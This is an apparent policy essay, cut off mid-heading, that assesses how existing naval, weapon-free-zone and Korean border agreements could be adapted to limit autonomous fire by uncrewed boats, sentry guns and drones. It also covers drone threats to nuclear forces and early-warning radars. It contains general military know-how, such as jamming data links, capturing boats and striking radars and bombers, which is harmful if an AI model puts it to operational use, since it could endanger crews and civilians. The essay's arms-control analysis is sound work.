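Software is already good at predicting collisions. If another vessel's bearing stays constant while its range falls, it is on a collision course, and dividing the range by the closing speed gives the time left. A receiver can detect when a radar stops sweeping the horizon and starts tracking a single target. An uncrewed boat can also broadcast warnings in several languages and check whether the other vessel turns.

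Another vessel's behavior is hard to interpret in peacetime. According to Japan, a Chinese frigate locked its fire-control radar on to a Japanese destroyer in the East China Sea in January 2013. China denied it, and nobody fired. A vessel that ignores a warning may have a broken radio, or its captain may want to make a point about sovereignty.

Telling these cases apart depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the vessel appeared. Suppose software flags 99% of real attackers but also 1% of harmless vessels. If one approach in 10,000 is an attack, only about 1% of the alarms are real. If relations worsen until one approach in 100 is an attack, half the alarms are real. The sensor readings could be identical in both situations, so judging an alarm also takes political knowledge, such as whether the rival has just recalled its ambassador or told its coastguard to be more assertive.

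An AI model on an uncrewed boat could read intelligence reports and estimate the chance of an attack, perhaps better than a tired watch officer. But the boat would need current reports, and a government may not want to store its secrets on a vessel that a rival could capture. Even if the model correctly put the chance of an attack at 50%, someone would still have to choose between risking the boat and risking the lives of a foreign crew. A government could decide in advance how likely an attack must be before the boat may fire, but it would have to do so without knowing the details of the crisis.

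### The agreements that already exist

Navies have several agreements on how to behave when they meet. The most widely accepted are the collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREGs, which specify which vessel gives way and what lights and signals vessels must use. The US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* with China (2014) affirms that the COLREGs apply to naval ships.

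The collision regulations cover every kind of watercraft, including uncrewed boats. The US Navy accepted this in the US Department of Defense's *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008), which lists four uncrewed boats that could not fully comply. The wording still assumes a crew, for example by requiring a lookout "by sight and hearing", and Shugart wants amendments on lights, distress signals and the responsibility of remote operators. The regulations work well between captains who want to avoid a collision, but a boat could also follow them perfectly during the first part of an attack.

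The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with deliberate intimidation. In the late 1960s, the two navies' ships had bumped one another and their aircraft had made threatening passes. The agreement forbids simulated attacks, launching objects toward the other side's ships and shining lights at their bridges, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance. The two navies exchange information on incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. Smith recounts in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention.

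The agreement has the best record of the group. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the superpowers were poor at the time, so détente alone cannot explain the improvement. But Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988, and Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

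The agreement's definitions cover only manned aircraft and warships with crews, so they exclude drones. Shugart points out that the Russian fighters that harassed an American MQ-9 over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

A second American–Soviet treaty has broader definitions. The *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1989) covers any military aircraft except spacecraft, and any warship or auxiliary ship, without mentioning a crew. It defines a commander as the individual with authority to command the craft, who could presumably be ashore. It targets four activities near the other side's forces in peacetime:

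- entering the other side's territory by accident or because of an emergency;
- using lasers in ways that could cause harm;
- hampering the other side's forces dangerously in a "Special Caution Area" that both sides have designated;
- interfering with command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment.

The last of these could cover jamming a drone's data link, if the drone might crash as a result. A side that detects such interference may tell the other, which must stop if it finds it is responsible. The 1989 treaty covered the drone in the Black Sea, but its list does not clearly include dumping fuel on a drone outside a Special Caution Area. The 1972 agreement prohibited the fighters' conduct but did not protect the drone. There is little public evidence of how often either side has invoked the 1989 treaty.

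Pacific navies adopted the Western Pacific Naval Symposium's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014), or CUES, at a meeting in Qingdao. The code is not legally binding, but it provides standard signals and phrases and advises captains not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at ships they meet, as Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* reported. Shugart reads the code as excluding uncrewed warships, but an uncrewed boat might qualify as a naval auxiliary because the code's definition of that term does not require a crew.

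The larger gap is that CUES applies only to naval ships and aircraft. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* notes that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement vessels. CUES does not cover commercial drones either. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* describes pictures, published in July 2026, of a Chinese destroyer closely approaching a company's drone boat about 73 miles off the Philippine island of Luzon.

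The United States and China signed two memoranda in November 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on behaviour in encounters. The National Interest's *MOUs* traces the American push for them to a dangerous Chinese intercept of a P-8 patrol aircraft that year. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) reports that a 2015 supplement on air encounters applies "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" and asks aircrew to avoid uncivil language. The 2014 encounter rules discourage shining lasers at people but, as Shugart notes, don't mention blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its link.

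Safety rules for encounters between Chinese and American ships have a poor record. CNAS cites Chinese warships that risked collision with American ships in 2018 and 2023. Weak wording only partly explains this. Shugart argues that China deliberately makes American operations near its coast seem riskier to discourage them, and safety rules are not much help against a captain who has orders to seem dangerous. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies had both come to see their encounters as a problem.

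### An autonomous incidents agreement

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would adapt the 1972 model to military systems with autonomy. In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), Kahn argued that states should settle the basic rules now, because accidents are certain and there is no established procedure to handle them. These proposals describe aims and possible contents, and CNAS's 2024 report adds draft provisions for the United States and China. A workable agreement would need at least five clauses.

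The first rule would cover identification. CNAS suggested in 2021 that paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts could show how autonomous a system is. But an outsider could easily misunderstand a signal about "levels of autonomy", and many boats switch between modes. A simpler rule would require each vessel to broadcast its owner, whether anyone is aboard and whether it has lost contact with its operators. The last item matters most to a nearby captain. Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly already shows two red lights in a vertical line, and states could agree on a similar signal for lost contact. However, thieves could also use these signals to learn when a boat is empty and out of contact.

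The second clause would set distances. The 1972 agreement tells ships to remain "well clear", which an experienced officer can interpret, but engineers would prefer a number. That number should depend on speed, because a vessel approaching at 10 knots takes six minutes to cover a nautical mile, while one at 40 knots takes 90 seconds. Diplomats would also have to decide which vessel must keep away from the other. If every uncrewed boat were entitled to empty water for a mile around it, five cheap boats could close a strait ten miles wide. Requiring the uncrewed boat to keep away avoids this, although a rival could then force the boats to move by sailing toward them.

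A third clause would specify how a boat responds when another vessel hails it. Shugart warns that uncrewed craft may lack equipment for the usual radio frequencies. The boat should at least monitor the international distress and calling channel, identify itself and answer with standard phrases like those in CUES. Fixed phrases are safer than the free conversation a current language model could hold, because engineers can link each phrase to a manoeuvre, so that the boat transmits "I am turning to starboard" only while it is turning to starboard. The boat must also be able to reply without its data link, since other captains may interpret silence as hostile intent.

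Under the fourth clause, each state would name a point of contact. Naval attachés can handle complaints after an incident, but they are too slow when a boat is three minutes from a collision. The contact should be a duty officer who can steer or stop the boat, backed by a hotline between military headquarters. Lawfare has suggested a US–China "AI hotline" modelled on the Cold War one, but according to CNAS's 2024 report, China has often refused to use military links when relations are bad. A direct radio call between the duty officer and the other ship's captain would at least not require permission from Beijing or Washington.

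The last clause would forbid an uncrewed boat to fire at a crewed vessel or aircraft without a human order. This is stricter than Horowitz and Scharre's "shoot-second" posture. It is also the hardest clause to verify. CNAS's 2024 report lists a craft's programmed rules for extreme situations among the things outsiders can't readily check. To discourage cheating, the agreement could treat every shot as a deliberate act of the state that owns the boat, so that no government could excuse one as a malfunction. That would give navies a strong reason to keep autonomous fire switched off, but it would also make a real malfunction more dangerous, because the state could no longer calm the other side by admitting to an accident. A better version would make the state pay compensation for any unauthorised shot but still let its government explain what happened.

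Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Its rules on behaviour have an advantage over most arms control because, as the 2021 report points out, other navies can watch what a boat does even if they cannot inspect its code.

### Two boats and a frigate at night

A hypothetical encounter illustrates how rules on firing differ. Two armed uncrewed boats are holding their positions in a disputed strait when a foreign frigate approaches at 20 knots.

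- **02:00** The frigate is six nautical miles from the eastern boat and heading toward it.
- **02:04** The eastern boat loses its data link. Its operators cannot tell whether the cause is jamming or a faulty antenna. The western boat's link still works.
- **02:06** At four miles, the frigate hails both boats. An operator answers for the western boat only.
- **02:09** At three miles, the frigate's crew point a fire-control radar at the silent boat to track it more precisely.
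- **02:15** At one mile, the frigate's crew fire a flare toward the boat to see whether anyone is aboard. The boat's infrared camera picks up a flash and a hot object coming toward it.

Under a return-fire rule, the boat may shoot if its software classifies an event as an attack on it. The lost link, the radar lock and the flash could easily lead to that classification. The boat opens fire, several sailors die, and the frigate destroys the boat. If the rule also allows the boats to defend each other, the western boat may join in unless its operator stops it within seconds. A rule requiring physical damage before the boat could return fire would have prevented the first shot.

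Under a withdraw rule, a boat that loses contact holds its fire, signals that it is out of contact and leaves. Suppose the eastern boat waits two minutes for the link to return, then turns directly away from the frigate at 15 knots. At 02:15 the frigate is still more than three miles behind and would not catch up until 02:54. The boat's retreat also gives the frigate's captain better evidence about its intentions, since few attackers retreat.

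Under a human-only rule, the eastern boat stays where it is and cannot fire until an operator orders it to, so it does not fire when the flare goes up. The western boat's operator can radio the frigate to explain that the other boat has lost contact and cannot shoot. But the frigate's captain cannot check this and might still sink an armed boat sitting silently a mile away.

| Rule | If it is only a flare | If the frigate is attacking | If the frigate wants to seize the boat |
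|---|---|---|---|
| Return fire | The boat may kill sailors by mistake | The boat shoots back but probably sinks | The boat holds fire, unless boarding counts as an attack |
| Withdraw | The boat is miles away | The boat may escape gunfire but not missiles | The frigate needs most of an hour to catch it |
| Human-only | The boat holds fire | The eastern boat sinks without a fight, but an operator can order the western boat to fire | The frigate can take it |

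A small boat gains little by returning fire here, because its gun is unlikely to save it from a frigate. Returning fire might gain more if the boats carried anti-ship missiles, but a mistaken shot would then kill many more people. The other two rules can be combined, since one governs where a boat goes when it loses contact and the other when it may shoot. The main weakness of combining them is that a rival could clear the strait of patrols by jamming the boats.

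### Harassment and capture

Critics can object that a vehicle known never to fire invites harassment or capture. Rivals have already seized unarmed American drones and faced few consequences. If the rule were published, they would learn that armed uncrewed boats are also safe to approach, and hostile crews could block the boats, foul their propellers with nets or tow them away.

The objection is correct that a navy will lose some boats through restraint. But a boat that never fires by itself can still fire when a person orders it to. While the link works, an operator can warn the other crew, consult a commander and authorise force if the law allows it. The boat has some protection because the rival cannot be sure that the operator won't authorise force, but it loses that protection when the link fails.

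Crewed escorts can respond even if the uncrewed boat loses its communications link. A ship 15 miles away can arrive in half an hour at 30 knots, soon enough to interrupt a slow tow. Keeping a warship nearby cancels part of the saving from having no crew on the boat, although one ship could cover several boats. It also exposes sailors to the kind of confrontation that uncrewed boats were meant to keep them out of.

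Scuttling, or deliberately sinking the boat, keeps the boat's weapons and software from the rival. The boat should flood itself, because an explosive charge could kill people who have climbed aboard. Flooding is slow, and divers could recover the wreck in shallow water, so the boat should also erase its codes. If the system wrongly detected a boarding after an ordinary collision, it would sink the boat needlessly but kill nobody.

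A diplomatic protest is the weakest reply on its own, but video evidence strengthens it. The drone boat off Luzon filmed the Chinese destroyer, which makes the encounter harder to deny. Publicity is unlikely to stop a government that wants to be seen driving foreign patrols away, but repeated seizures could justify compensation claims, more escorts or an end to naval cooperation.

Autonomous fire would also solve less of the problem than the objection implies, because a boat that only returns fire cannot stop unarmed sailors from towing it away.

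## Weapon-free and demilitarised zones as models

A zone agreement keeps certain weapons, or whole armies, out of a place altogether, whereas rules for encounters apply when rival forces meet. Governments have decades of experience with zones that exclude nuclear weapons, tanks or troops, and Horowitz and Scharre's off-limits areas would extend the idea to autonomous systems.

Any such agreement has to settle where the boundary runs, what the parties may not bring or do inside it, what obligations outside powers have, who may pass through, who inspects, and how a party can leave.

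| | Tlatelolco (1967) | Bangkok (1995) | Antarctic (1959) | Sinai (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Latin America, the Caribbean and a wide belt of ocean | Southeast Asian territory, continental shelves and exclusive economic zones | Everything south of 60° S | Four mapped zones, three in Egypt and one in Israel |
| Forbidden | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests | Troops and weapons above set numbers |
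| Outside powers | Two protocols, both fully ratified | One protocol, unsigned by any nuclear power as of mid-2025 | Members must discourage violations by anyone | A multinational force supplies observers |
| Transit | Not mentioned | Existing rights of passage continue, and each member decides on port visits | High-seas rights continue | Free passage through the Strait of Tiran |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency | The same agency, plus fact-finding missions | Any voting member, anywhere, at any time | At least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request |
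| Exit | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, after another member's breach | Only after a deadlock over amendments | No exit clause |

### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean belong to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. They may not test, make, store or deploy nuclear weapons, or let anyone else do so on their territory. The ban would mean little if the nuclear powers ignored it, so the treaty has two protocols for states outside the region. Under the first, Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States accept the ban in the territories they govern in the region. Under the second, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members.

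The Falklands War exposed a gap in these promises. Some of the British warships that sailed for the islands in 1982 carried nuclear depth charges, although Britain had accepted the ban for the islands. In 2003 the British government admitted this but said the weapons had never entered the islands' territorial waters and that it had therefore kept to the treaty. No outsider could have checked this at the time. A zone that banned armed boats only within 12 nautical miles of shore would have a similar weakness, because a boat waiting just outside could reach the coast in 18 minutes at 40 knots.

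The Bangkok Treaty, Southeast Asia's equivalent, extends much further out to sea, which is one of the main reasons the nuclear powers have not signed its protocol. The protocol would forbid them to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, so an American submarine in the South China Sea could not launch a nuclear missile at a target thousands of miles away. Several of the zone's boundaries are disputed, so the nuclear powers could not know exactly where their promise applied. They also worried about transit, even though the treaty preserves existing rights of passage. In 2012 the nuclear powers were about to sign, but ASEAN postponed the ceremony because several of them wanted to attach reservations. China said in 2025 that it was ready to sign.

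Ngô's proposed ASEAN agreement on lethal AI is modelled on this treaty and could have the same problem. Naval powers would probably resist any ban on sending armed uncrewed boats through a busy strait. They would have less reason to resist a rule about who gives the order to fire, because the boats could still pass.

### Antarctica and the Sinai

The Antarctic Treaty addresses the worry that a government weakens its territorial claim by keeping its forces out. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. Under Article IV, joining the treaty leaves every claim as it was, and nothing a state does there while the treaty is in force can support a new one. A similar article could protect a legal claim to a strait, but it could not stop a rival from moving crewed ships into the empty water.

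The treaty also gives observers unusually broad access. They may enter any station at any time, board ships and aircraft where they load or unload, and observe from the air. States may use soldiers and military equipment for science, so inspectors have to judge what the equipment is for, which is fairly easy at a remote research station. But no government keeps important forces in Antarctica, so openness there reveals little of military value. A navy would be much more reluctant to let a rival's experts aboard its newest armed boat.

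After several wars, Egypt and Israel agreed in their 1979 peace treaty to limit their forces in zones on both sides of the border. Egypt may keep up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the part of the Sinai nearest the Suez Canal. It may keep up to 4,000 lightly armed border troops in the middle of the peninsula, and the strip along the Israeli border is reserved for police and international observers. Neither side may fly combat or reconnaissance aircraft over these last two zones. Israel may keep up to 4,000 troops but no tanks in a narrow strip on its own side. The Soviet Union opposed a UN force, so Egypt and Israel set up the Multinational Force and Observers with American help. It has checked the limits since 1982.

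These limits give Israel time to respond, because an Egyptian armoured force would have to cross most of a peninsula about 200 kilometres wide, in view of observers and satellites, before it could attack. The two governments can also change the limits by agreement. After 2011 Israel let Egypt send many more troops and armoured vehicles into the restricted zones to fight jihadists, though by 2025 Israeli officials were complaining that Egypt had gone beyond what Israel had approved. This flexibility probably helped the treaty survive, but it means outsiders can't tell from the text how many tanks are allowed.

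### The 2018 inter-Korean agreement

The closest precedent for a limit on uncrewed systems is the Comprehensive Military Agreement that North and South Korea signed on 19 September 2018. It created buffer zones along the Military Demarcation Line, where the fighting in the Korean War stopped in 1953. From 1 November 2018, each type of aircraft had to stay a set distance from the line:

| Aircraft | Eastern sector | Western sector |
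|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft with a crew | 40 km | 20 km |
| Helicopters | 10 km | 10 km |
| Drones | 15 km | 10 km |
| Balloons | 25 km | 25 km |

The agreement measures its distances for drones from the line itself. The Korea Times' *U.S. military drone flies over inter-Korean border area, prompts civilian evacuation* (2026) gives the same distances but measures them from the Demilitarized Zone, which extends two kilometres on each side of the line. The agreement exempted airliners, and it also exempted rescue, medical and firefighting flights if the other side was notified.

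The drone rule applied to armed and unarmed drones alike, however their operators controlled them. An observer therefore had to know only an aircraft's type, location and owner. Even these facts can be hard to establish. According to The Korea Times, South Korean forces detected a drone near the border on 30 July 2026 and apparently could not tell at once whether it came from the North. An alert advised residents of the Cheorwon area to take shelter. The drone belonged to US Marines training with South Korean marines.

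Under the agreement, each side also withdrew from 11 guard posts inside the Demilitarized Zone, and inspectors crossed the demarcation line that December to check. Both sides promised to cover the barrels of their coastal guns and close the gun ports. Before using force on land or at sea, troops had to broadcast two warnings and then fire two rounds of warning shots.

#### Compliance

*North Korea broke now-defunct military pact with South 3,600 times* (Kim, 2024) reports that South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff had counted about 3,600 Northern violations of the September 19 Agreement by January 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Violated September 19 Agreement 4,050 Times* gives a later count, up to June 2024. Its figures came from the defence ministry, through a lawmaker who opposed restoring the agreement. Of the 4,050 violations, 4,030 were open gun ports. A crew may open a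 port to prepare to fire, or only to air the emplacement. The other 20 violations matter much more. They apparently include about 350 artillery rounds that North Korea fired into the sea in January 2024, after it had renounced the agreement.

The same lawmaker said that the South had committed no violations, which is hard to accept. In December 2022 Northern drones flew into the South, and the South sent its own drones north in response. United Nations Command (2023), the American-led body that supervises the armistice, found that both sides' flights had violated the armistice but that the South's attempts to shoot down the intruders had complied with it. The finding did not cover the 2018 agreement, but a drone cannot cross the line without passing through its no-fly zone. Ji (2023) reported in *South & North Korea breached armistice agreement by flying drones* that South Korea called its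 flights self-defence.

In *The Failure of the 9/19 Comprehensive Military Agreement*, Sukjoon Yoon (2024) argues that much of the agreement duplicated older limits and that its vagueness led to repeated accusations. North Korea defended its drone flights and artillery drills as responses to American and South Korean exercises, even though those exercises took place far from the buffer zones. Yoon still credits the agreement with making the peninsula more stable.

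#### Collapse and attempts at restoration

In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, which violated UN Security Council resolutions but not the military agreement (The Diplomat, *What Was in the Now Scrapped Inter-Korea Military Agreement*, 2023). South Korea still suspended the no-fly clause so that it could resume surveillance near the line (The Korea Times, 2023). A day later the North renounced the whole agreement and said it would "never be bound" by it (DW, *North Korea ends military agreement with South*, 2023). The South suspended the remaining clauses in June 2024.

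DW noted that the no-fly clause had long been unpopular with the South Korean military. One likely reason is that it kept reconnaissance drones away from the border as well as armed ones. A clause that limited only autonomous fire would have let the South keep watching the North's artillery, giving it less reason to leave the agreement.

President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, promised to restore the agreement in stages. In February 2026 his unification minister said the government would pursue a partial restoration, beginning with the no-fly zone. Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone* that three South Korean civilians had flown drones into the North four times since the previous September. An intelligence employee and two military officers were allegedly also involved, according to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026* (2026). A no-fly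 zone that covers drones therefore has to bind private owners as well as armies. The minister proposed prison terms for unauthorised flights.

South Korea could not restore the no-fly zone by itself, because American forces fly there too. Financial News' *Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026) reported that Seoul had failed to win the American forces' cooperation. The government also had to consult the American commander in South Korea because he leads the UN Command, which controls some of the area (Financial News, 2026). The United States had never signed the 2018 agreement, which, unlike the Treaty of Tlatelolco, had no protocols for outside powers.

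In August, Lee did not mention restoring the military agreement in his annual Liberation Day speech (Edaily, *President Lee's Liberation Day Speech Omits Restoring the Military Agreement*, 2026). By late October the South was still only asking for talks, and the North had ignored a similar offer the previous November. Meanwhile, both sides are investing in drones. The South's new drone agency opened days after Kim Jong Un attended a drone exhibition (Park, *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*, 2026).

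### Sentry guns on the Korean and Israeli borders

Some weapons on these borders may already be able to fire on their own. In 2010 South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a fixed gun made by Samsung Techwin, in the Demilitarized Zone. It can detect a person more than two kilometres away, follow them with its machine gun and challenge them for a password. A Samsung researcher told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine reported that the gun also had an automatic mode. In 2010 a company spokesman told *Stars and Stripes* that the guns could not fire automatically at what they detected. The company may have changed the design or described it differently.

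The South Korean company DoDAAM has sold its Super aEgis II gun abroad. One of its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but customers asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. No treaty required these safeguards, but an operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then order it to shoot.

Israel has had remotely controlled machine guns along the Gaza border since about 2008. Soldiers watch the cameras from control rooms and need a commander's approval to fire. In 2007 an Israeli officer told *Defense News* that a human would have to stay in the loop at least in the first phases of deployment, which left open the possibility of removing the human later. Public evidence about how these guns operate comes mostly from armies and manufacturers, who have an interest in reassuring people.

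If those accounts are right, a ban on autonomous fire in a border zone would change little from day to day, but it would stop either army from switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and make a later software upgrade that allowed autonomous fire a breach. The ban would be a disadvantage in an attack like the one on 7 October 2023, when Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israel's communications towers and some of the guns. A gun that could fire without its operators might have kept shooting after the towers failed, if Hamas had not already hit it. But it might also have shot at unarmed people near the fence, or at Israeli soldiers.

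A gun that fires at anyone who crosses the line between the two Koreas would have a similar problem. In August 2024 a North Korean soldier walked across to defect. Others cross while building fortifications. South Korea counted 50 such crossings in 2026, according to ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026), and responded with broadcasts and warning shots. The two armies disagree about where the line runs, and some of the old markers have disappeared, so a gun that relied on the South's map could shoot soldiers who believed they were on their own side.

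Mines on the Korean border already explode without a human order. ABC News reports that mine blasts injured three South Korean soldiers in September 2026, and that South Korea concluded the North had laid the mines on the South's side of the border. North Korea denied responsibility. A border agreement that restricted a few sentry guns but not the mines would leave out the most common weapons there that work without a human order.

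### A weapon and its setting

The strongest objection to using these zones as models is that autonomy is often a setting rather than an object like a warhead or a tank. Observers could count armed boats as they count tanks in the Sinai, but they could not tell from the count whether each boat was in autonomous mode.

Even physical weapons can be hard to check for. In 1985 New Zealand, which had a policy of keeping nuclear weapons out, refused a visit by the American destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried them. New Zealand's officials had no way to inspect the ship's magazine.

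The larger difference is how long a violation takes. To break the Sinai limits seriously, Egypt would have to move hundreds of vehicles, which would give Israel time to respond. A navy could switch its boats to autonomous fire in seconds, and the first visible sign might be a shot. A ban on autonomous fire therefore gives the other side almost no warning of a violation. It can still prevent accidents between governments that both want to avoid them, because neither would have a reason to switch to autonomous fire secretly.

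The Korean rule on gun ports is a useful comparison because it let the guns stay on the coast but restricted their condition, and the other side could see whether the ports were closed. The rule produced thousands of alleged violations, most of them trivial, and opponents of the agreement used the total to discredit it. A visible sign of a boat's setting, such as a coloured light, could lead to similar allegations whenever a bulb failed. It would also be easier to fake than a closed port, since a light does not physically stop a gun from firing. Checking the software itself raises separate problems of access and secrecy.

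### Two model clauses

The simplest zone would exclude armed uncrewed systems altogether:

> No Party shall place or operate an armed uncrewed system in the Zone. An armed uncrewed system is any vehicle, vessel, aircraft or fixed gun that has no crew aboard and either carries a weapon, has a mounting for one, or is itself a weapon. This applies whoever or whatever controls the system. A vessel may pass through an international strait in the Zone without stopping if its owner gives 24 hours' notice and its weapons stay covered. This article does not affect any claim to territory or waters. A Party may leave by giving 90 days' notice.

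A narrower clause would let the systems stay but require a human order for each attack:

> In the Zone, no Party's weapon shall fire at a person, vehicle, vessel, aircraft or building until a human operator has examined current information about that target and ordered that attack. Software may not give the order, whether it runs on the weapon or elsewhere. A weapon that loses contact with its operators shall not fire. This article does not cover landmines or fire at incoming missiles and shells. If a weapon fires without a human order, the Party that owns it shall inform the other Party within 24 hours and hand over the record of the engagement. A Party may leave by giving 90 days' notice.

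The exclusion of landmines keeps the second clause from becoming a mine treaty, but in Korea negotiators would need a separate rule for them. The two clauses have quite different effects on the same equipment:

| Equipment in the zone | If the clause bars armed uncrewed systems | If the clause bars autonomous fire |
|---|---|---|
| Armed boat under remote control | Must leave | May stay |
| Sentry gun that needs human approval | Must go | May stay |
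| Crewed frigate with a gun that can fire by itself | May stay, with no limit on the gun | May stay, but a human must order each attack |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | May stay | May stay |

The first clause is easier to check, although a small boat can hide explosives below deck. It excludes many weapons that a human fully controls, but allows a crewed frigate to fire automatically. It would also push navies to send crewed ships where a mistaken shot is most dangerous. The second clause addresses the danger directly and requires each side to give up less, but a rival has to take much more on trust.

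On a narrow land border with fixed positions, the first clause is probably the better choice, because neither side needs to send armed robots through and soldiers can guard the fence. In a strait, naval powers would be more likely to accept the second clause. The parties could also vary the limits within the zone, as Egypt and Israel did. For example, they might bar armed uncrewed boats within five nautical miles of an agreed middle line and bar autonomous fire in the rest of the strait. If both sides complied, their armed boats would be at least ten nautical miles apart. A boat that turned toward the other side's at 40 knots would take 15 minutes to reach it, five times as long as the operator in the original encounter had to decide. It would visibly break the agreement within the first half of that time.

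## Limits near nuclear forces and early-warning systems

Even an unarmed uncrewed boat can cause alarm near nuclear forces. Suppose the disputed strait leads to a port where one state keeps its missile submarines, and the other state's boat waits outside the port with sonar. The first state has to consider whether the boat could follow its submarines to sea and guide a torpedo to them.

A nuclear-armed state deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one. It may keep weapons for this purpose on submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers, and it watches for incoming missiles with radars and satellites. Leaders who fear losing these forces in a crisis can disperse them, but launchers and submarines leaving their bases can look like preparations for an attack. Leaders can also raise the alert level, which makes an accidental launch more likely, or plan to launch as soon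 as their sensors report an attack, which leaves little time to check whether the report is false. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) lists such launch-on-warning policies among the ways a state might respond to new threats.

Conventional weapons can also make a state fear losing its nuclear forces. An attacker once needed nuclear weapons to destroy those forces. Trinkunas and Lin worry that an attacker with good enough conventional weapons might strike, betting that its victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* adds that perceived vulnerability can be as destabilising as actual vulnerability. A drone that cannot trail a submarine can therefore still be destabilising if the submarine's owner overestimates the drone.

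### Four threats and how far they have developed

Uncrewed vessels are still poor at trailing missile submarines. These submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that drones would struggle to follow one because their own machinery drowns out faint sounds and they carry little energy. A Chinese study calculated that a large underwater vehicle with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about 12 days. A missile submarine can stay at sea for more than two months.

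The vehicles would therefore have to work as a relay, and none could know in advance where the next handover would happen. If each could signal to its successor over a distance *d*, covering a patrol area *A* would take roughly *A/d²* vehicles. For 10 million square kilometres of ocean and a range of 10 kilometres, Stefanick gets 100,000. A range of 20 kilometres would cut that to 25,000, but the submarine could hear the louder signal more easily, and better software would not remove this trade-off.

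The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues the opposite, that thousands of hard-to-detect drones could one day leave American missile submarines vulnerable. Stefanick's case is stronger for the open ocean, because it identifies the physical limits such a fleet would have to overcome. It is less reassuring near a port, where a drone only needs to detect a submarine leaving. Chinese and Russian submarines are also more exposed than American ones. They patrol in bastions, seas close to home where their own navies can protect them but American attack submarines may search for them. Even there, Stefanick expects uncrewed vehicles to be more useful for guarding the submarines than for hunting them.

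*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that mobile launchers survive mainly because an attacker has to find one and track it until a weapon arrives. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), the former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller wrote that commercial satellites could already photograph the same spot several times a day, and that software could search the pictures. She expected that in 20 or 25 years the nuclear powers would no longer be able to hide their retaliatory forces.

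Drones can shorten the time between finding a launcher and hitting it, if they can survive overhead. In June 2025 Israel used drones and crewed aircraft to hunt Iranian missile launchers and said it had put about half of them out of action. Israel had first crippled Iran's air defences, which would be much harder in Russia or China. Destroying half the launchers would also be far from enough against nuclear missiles. If an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it would miss ten out of a hundred on average. To have even a 50% chance of destroying all hundred, it would need a 99.3% chance against each. A state with only ten launchers is in more danger, because an attacker with a 90% chance against each would have about a 35% chance of destroying them all.

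Bomber bases and warning radars are much easier targets, because they are large and their locations are known. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and others flew about 1,500 kilometres to attack a second radar near Orsk. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian bomber bases, and American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft. Operators controlled the drones through mobile phone networks, but Ukraine said that software took over in some drones that lost their signal.

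Russia's published doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia did not use them after either attack, and Trinkunas and Lin observe that deep conventional strikes in this war have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to think the strikes were the start of a nuclear attack. It might have judged the same strikes very differently if they had come from the United States.

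Many satellites that support nuclear operations orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) explains that a missile from the ground would take hours to get there, so the target might have time to move. A spacecraft already in a similar orbit is a greater danger. It could grab, destroy or jam the other satellite, or gather intelligence for a later attack, according to War on the Rocks. In mid-2025 two Chinese satellites appeared to dock at this altitude, probably to test refuelling, while American inspection satellites watched from nearby. Neither Chinese satellite was a warning satellite, but a spacecraft that can dock with a partner could probably also disable an adversary's satellite.

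### What the proposals would forbid

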